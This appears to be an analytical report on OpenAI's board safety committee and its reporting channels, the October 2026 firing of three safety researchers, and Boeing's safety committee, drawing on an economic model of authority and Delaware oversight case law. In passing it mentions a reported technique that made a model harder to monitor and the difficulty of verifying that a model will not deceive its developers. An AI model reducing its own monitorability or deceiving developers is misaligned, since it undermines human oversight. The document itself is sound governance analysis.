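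It is not known whether they then tried Compliance or the Integrity Line, or whether anyone told the committee. The policy might not have helped if they had escalated the warning, because senior executives knew about the problem and had decided to continue. Compliance could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision. This is the strongest reason to think the safety track applies the wrong test. When the executives are the problem, a report needs to reach someone who can overrule them, which at OpenAI means the board.

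### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is about their contact with outside evaluators and their handling of information. None is known to have reported anything through the Integrity Line, so the case can't show how OpenAI treats people who use it. But it is relevant to whether staff know what they may say, and to whom.

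OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

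The researchers deny wrongdoing, and their three accounts are quite different:

- Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with the group. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
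- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and discussed the work with board members and top executives.

All three also denied being the source for The Information's report that Astra used a technique that made it harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such techniques.

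Some of the reported details are more favourable to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. Redwood was one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to Greenblatt may have been legitimate work. But OpenAI can't check what its staff told an outsider if the messages delete themselves, and the Raising Concerns Policy lists using unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect.

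Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may be unable to publish the evidence for legal or privacy reasons, but it has given one explanation for what look like three separate cases. The researchers' strongest point is that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. If so, "clear policies" is a poor description of what Korbak had to follow. This argument doesn't help Wang in the same way, because the rules about reading an executive's email were presumably always clear and her defence is that it was an accident.

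The law probably doesn't protect the dismissed staff as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California law generally protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private groups or the press. He thought it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, but said this didn't make the dismissals right. Nolan (2026), who quoted him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted that the timing was awkward because AI companies were beginning to invite such organisations in. Staff who work with the new embedded assessors now have a reason to be careful about what they say.

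OpenAI's Integrity Line hotline hides a reporter's identity, but an employee who has heard that investigators looked through colleagues' personal phones may not want to rely on it.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin, they complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar had left out the two employees' warnings about testing.

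Korbak, Wang and Balesni had already taken their case to those responsible for oversight in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October and addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They did not ask for their jobs back, but asked OpenAI to keep its promise about embedded evaluators, stop making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

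OpenAI defended the dismissals on X the next day, but as of early December the committee is not publicly known to have answered the letter. It may have replied privately or looked into the matter. It could have publicly answered the last request, about the rules on outside contact, without taking a side on the dismissals, because staff need to know those rules whether or not these three broke them.

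## When does a board safety committee have real power?

A board safety committee has real power when it can learn about problems without relying on the executives it oversees, and when those executives can't easily go ahead without its approval. OpenAI's committee has a fairly clear right to halt a release. How much control this gives it over releases depends on how it gets its information, how much a halt would hurt the company, and what would happen to its members afterwards.

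### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control. OpenAI's directors had only formal authority when they dismissed Altman in 2023. The paper mainly examines how people can lose control less visibly, because they don't know enough.

In their model, a principal has the right to choose one project out of several, or none. A subordinate investigates the projects and recommends one. Their examples of such a pair include a board of directors and a company's management. Both sides have to spend time and effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

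- The principal is informed. She picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends.
- Only the subordinate is informed. The principal approves the recommendation, because at least one project is very bad and she might pick it if she chose blindly.
- Neither is informed. Nobody proposes anything and nothing happens.

The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the principal's chance of being informed and e is the subordinate's. With invented values of E = 0.3 and e = 0.9, he gets his way 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time, although the principal could have overruled him on every occasion. She makes her own choice 30% of the time, and in the other 7% nothing happens. A stronger right to overrule him would not change the 63%, but doubling her chance of being informed to 0.6 would cut it to 36%.

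It is sensible for the principal to approve what she can't check, as long as she and the agent want roughly similar things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the agent's is worth 50 to her on average. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, this policy earns her 0.3 × 100 + 0.63 × 50 = 61.5. If she rejected everything she had not checked herself, she would earn only 30.

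A safety committee differs from this principal because a dangerous model could be much worse than no model. Aghion and Tirole acknowledged this limit in a footnote. If some proposals are worse than doing nothing, an uninformed principal can still use her authority by withholding approval until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't one of them. But she has to be able to verify the proof. A committee could check fairly easily that OpenAI had run a particular test, but it would be much harder to check a claim that a model will not deceive its developers.

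Busy overseers also lose control in the model. A principal with many subordinates knows less about each, and one who must decide urgently is more likely to approve after a cursory look. The economists gave the example of directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them and usually have to accept it. Both problems probably apply to OpenAI's part-time committee.

OpenAI's published rules most resemble a variant the economists called contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can start without permission and the principal can stop him later but loses something by doing so. Suppose the committee would lose the equivalent of 10, in lost sales and angry colleagues, by halting a launch. It would then let through any problem whose harm it put at less than 10, even if it fully understood the problem. It would have less to lose by asking for a fix before the company had committed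 to a date.

A principal with more formal power may hear less from a subordinate. When their interests differ a lot, the subordinate may withhold information because a well-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. If this applies to OpenAI, the committee's power to halt releases gives executives some reason to be careful about what they tell it, which makes other sources of information more valuable.

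### Why Delaware law encourages these committees

Directors of a Delaware corporation have a personal reason to create a safety committee. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, they must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, and shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf if they don't.

A shareholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, alleging that they had failed to make that effort. In 2015 the company had recalled all its products after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that killed three people. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, an opinion by Chief Justice Strine (2019). According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers received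 ten positive listeria tests during 2014. The minutes of that year's board meetings mention none of them, but they record that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors regularly visited its plants. The court rejected this argument because the inspectors' reports went to managers and the board had no system for hearing about them.

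The court requires little of directors. They must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable board-level monitoring and reporting system, and then oversee it. The judges did not ask how well such a system works. Strine noted that these lawsuits usually fail when the board has a relevant committee, regular reports on the risk, or outside monitors. A committee can therefore protect directors in court even if it rarely changes anything.

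In September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit against Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) placed the ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability for failing to oversee a company's core risks. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal advised boards to document their safety monitoring as well as carry it out, because Delaware law lets shareholders demand a company's books and records. Boeing's board later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

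Neither ruling followed a trial. The judges had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true, so they did not decide whether the directors had behaved this way.

After these cases, a cautious lawyer would recommend a safety committee to almost any board with a dangerous product, so the existence of OpenAI's committee is weak evidence of its power. OpenAI has not said that it created the committee for legal protection. It also faces less legal pressure than Boeing did, because the committee belongs to a nonprofit, whose directors answer to the attorneys general rather than to shareholders.

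Under the doctrine, directors who knowingly ignore a warning can be liable, while directors who never hear of the problem are usually safe if they had a reasonable reporting system. A committee that wants to avoid trouble in court therefore has a reason to meet regularly, but less reason to look for bad news.

### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing set up its committee in circumstances a little like OpenAI's. In April 2019, after the two crashes, its board formed a temporary committee to review how the company designed and developed aircraft. The five-month review led to a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing (2019) announced its three members in September: Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines, and two directors, one of whom had run an energy company and the other an airline. None of them was a Boeing executive, whereas most members of OpenAI's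 first committee worked for OpenAI.

The Boeing board also recommended creating a product safety organisation that would report to both senior executives and the committee, and would investigate anonymous concerns and cases of undue pressure. It recommended that engineers across the company report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual businesses.

Five days later Boeing (2019) adopted these recommendations. Beth Pasztor, the new head of product safety, would report jointly to the committee and the chief engineer, and her organisation would receive reports from an anonymous reporting system. In 2021 the company added a chief aerospace safety officer, who reported regularly to the committee, according to Boeing (2022). OpenAI is not known to have given its committee anything similar.

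On paper, then, Boeing did much of what a critic of OpenAI might ask for. In February 2024 an expert panel published a detailed account of how this had worked. Congress had ordered the review, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had chosen the panel. Its members carried out more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, described a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Several of the findings concerned reporting:

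- Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the reporting portal Boeing had launched in 2019, and preferred to tell their managers.
- Concerns that went to managers did not consistently enter the company's safety system, so the panel could not verify that anyone tracked and resolved them.
- A manager who controlled pay and promotions might also investigate a report from within their own reporting chain. Some employees hesitated to raise concerns because they feared retaliation.
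- Some engineers had hardly any contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the "on paper" change.

The panel also looked at executive pay. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022, although the board's safety committee advised on the safety measures used to set bonuses.

The panel also found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, though managers could still punish them through pay and furlough decisions. The panel did not judge the board committee itself, whose members may have pushed for more than they got. But many Boeing employees still did not trust the system, even though the company had had four and a half years, an anonymous channel and a committee with its own reporting line. OpenAI's newer arrangements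 probably need at least as much checking.

The review was already under way in January 2024, when a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. That September the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. It was tracking the completion of each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA did not say how many Boeing had completed, and completing a recommendation would not prove that employees had started to trust Speak Up.

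### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that Boeing needs the FAA's approval before airlines can carry passengers on a new design, so its board committee is one check among several. OpenAI gives outside evaluators some access and has to follow laws on managing risk, but it doesn't need comparable approval to release a model. If its executives misjudge a model's safety, the committee may be the last body able to stop the launch. A weakness that would be tolerable in Boeing's committee could therefore matter much more in OpenAI's.

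The FAA is not fully independent of Boeing, since over 1,000 people at the company perform functions the FAA has delegated. It also certified the 737 MAX before the crashes. Still, it can require evidence and refuse approval, and Congress could order a review with hundreds of interviews. No known review has examined OpenAI's safety culture as thoroughly.

The products differ too. Airlines use an aircraft design for decades, and investigators have long experience of working out why aircraft crash. OpenAI may replace a model within months, and its staff don't always understand why a model behaves as it does, so the committee has less time and weaker evidence for each decision.

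OpenAI's committee looks stronger than Boeing's in one respect, because the states' terms explicitly let it halt a release. When Boeing announced its committee in 2019, it made the committee responsible for overseeing and ensuring safety but did not mention a power to stop production or deliveries.

### Five tests

The economic model, the court cases and Boeing's record suggest five tests of whether a safety committee has real authority:

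1. Independent information. The committee needs ways to learn about problems that don't depend on executives, or it will mostly approve what they propose. OpenAI's committee is due to receive the embedded assessors' unredacted findings and should have regular contact with safety staff. Otherwise it seems to rely on executives' briefings and on what Compliance passes on, so it meets this test only in part.
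2. A decision that must be sought. An uninformed committee can demand proof if the launch has to wait for its answer. OpenAI's published rules don't make the chief executive ask, though Kolter's testimony about a "final review" suggests that this sometimes happens in practice.
3. Willingness to bear the cost of a halt. Members must be prepared to cost the company money and anger people they work with. Kolter's committee formally requested two delays, but they met no pushback, so they reveal little about whether it would hold back a flagship model for months.
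4. Protection from removal. The principal in the economic model keeps her authority whatever she decides, but a real committee member can lose the job. The Foundation's board, which includes Altman, can change the committee's membership, and no published rule protects a member who keeps blocking launches.
5. A visible record. Someone outside has to be able to find out what the committee knew and what it did. OpenAI has published almost nothing of this kind, although the attorneys general may be able to obtain more.

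*Marchand* is a warning about the third test. One Blue Bell director had voted against the chief executive on whether the same person should be both chief executive and chairman. The lower court took this as a sign of independence. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the director owed his career to the chief executive's family, and deciding to sue someone is much harder than opposing them in a vote on governance. A committee's record on easy decisions is similarly weak evidence of how it would act on a hard one. D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman is a partial exception.

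Of these tests, independent information probably matters most, because even a brave and secure committee is of little use if it doesn't know about a problem. Requiring the committee's approval comes next, because it also helps get evidence from executives. OpenAI could improve on both by assigning the committee a few staff of its own and writing its final review into the published rules, without giving it any new power to halt releases.

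### Can a committee be effective in private?

A defender of OpenAI's committee could object that these tests, especially the fifth, favour public conflict over results. If a committee announced every disagreement, people might stop telling it things, much as the economic model predicts when the two sides' interests diverge.

Aghion and Tirole support this objection. They warned that anyone who measures authority by counting how often a superior overrules subordinates must correct for self-censorship, because subordinates don't propose what they know will be rejected. They also distinguished approving proposals out of ignorance from choosing to intervene only in important matters. A superior who intervenes only in serious cases can have great influence and very few recorded vetoes. Kolter's testimony would fit a committee like that.

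This is a good argument against judging the committee by how many launches it has publicly stopped, but a weaker one against keeping a record that outsiders can eventually check. The Blue Bell shareholder had to obtain the board's minutes before he could allege that the board had heard nothing about listeria. OpenAI's committee could keep its advice confidential during a launch decision and then give the attorneys general a full account, including what it asked for and whether it got it.
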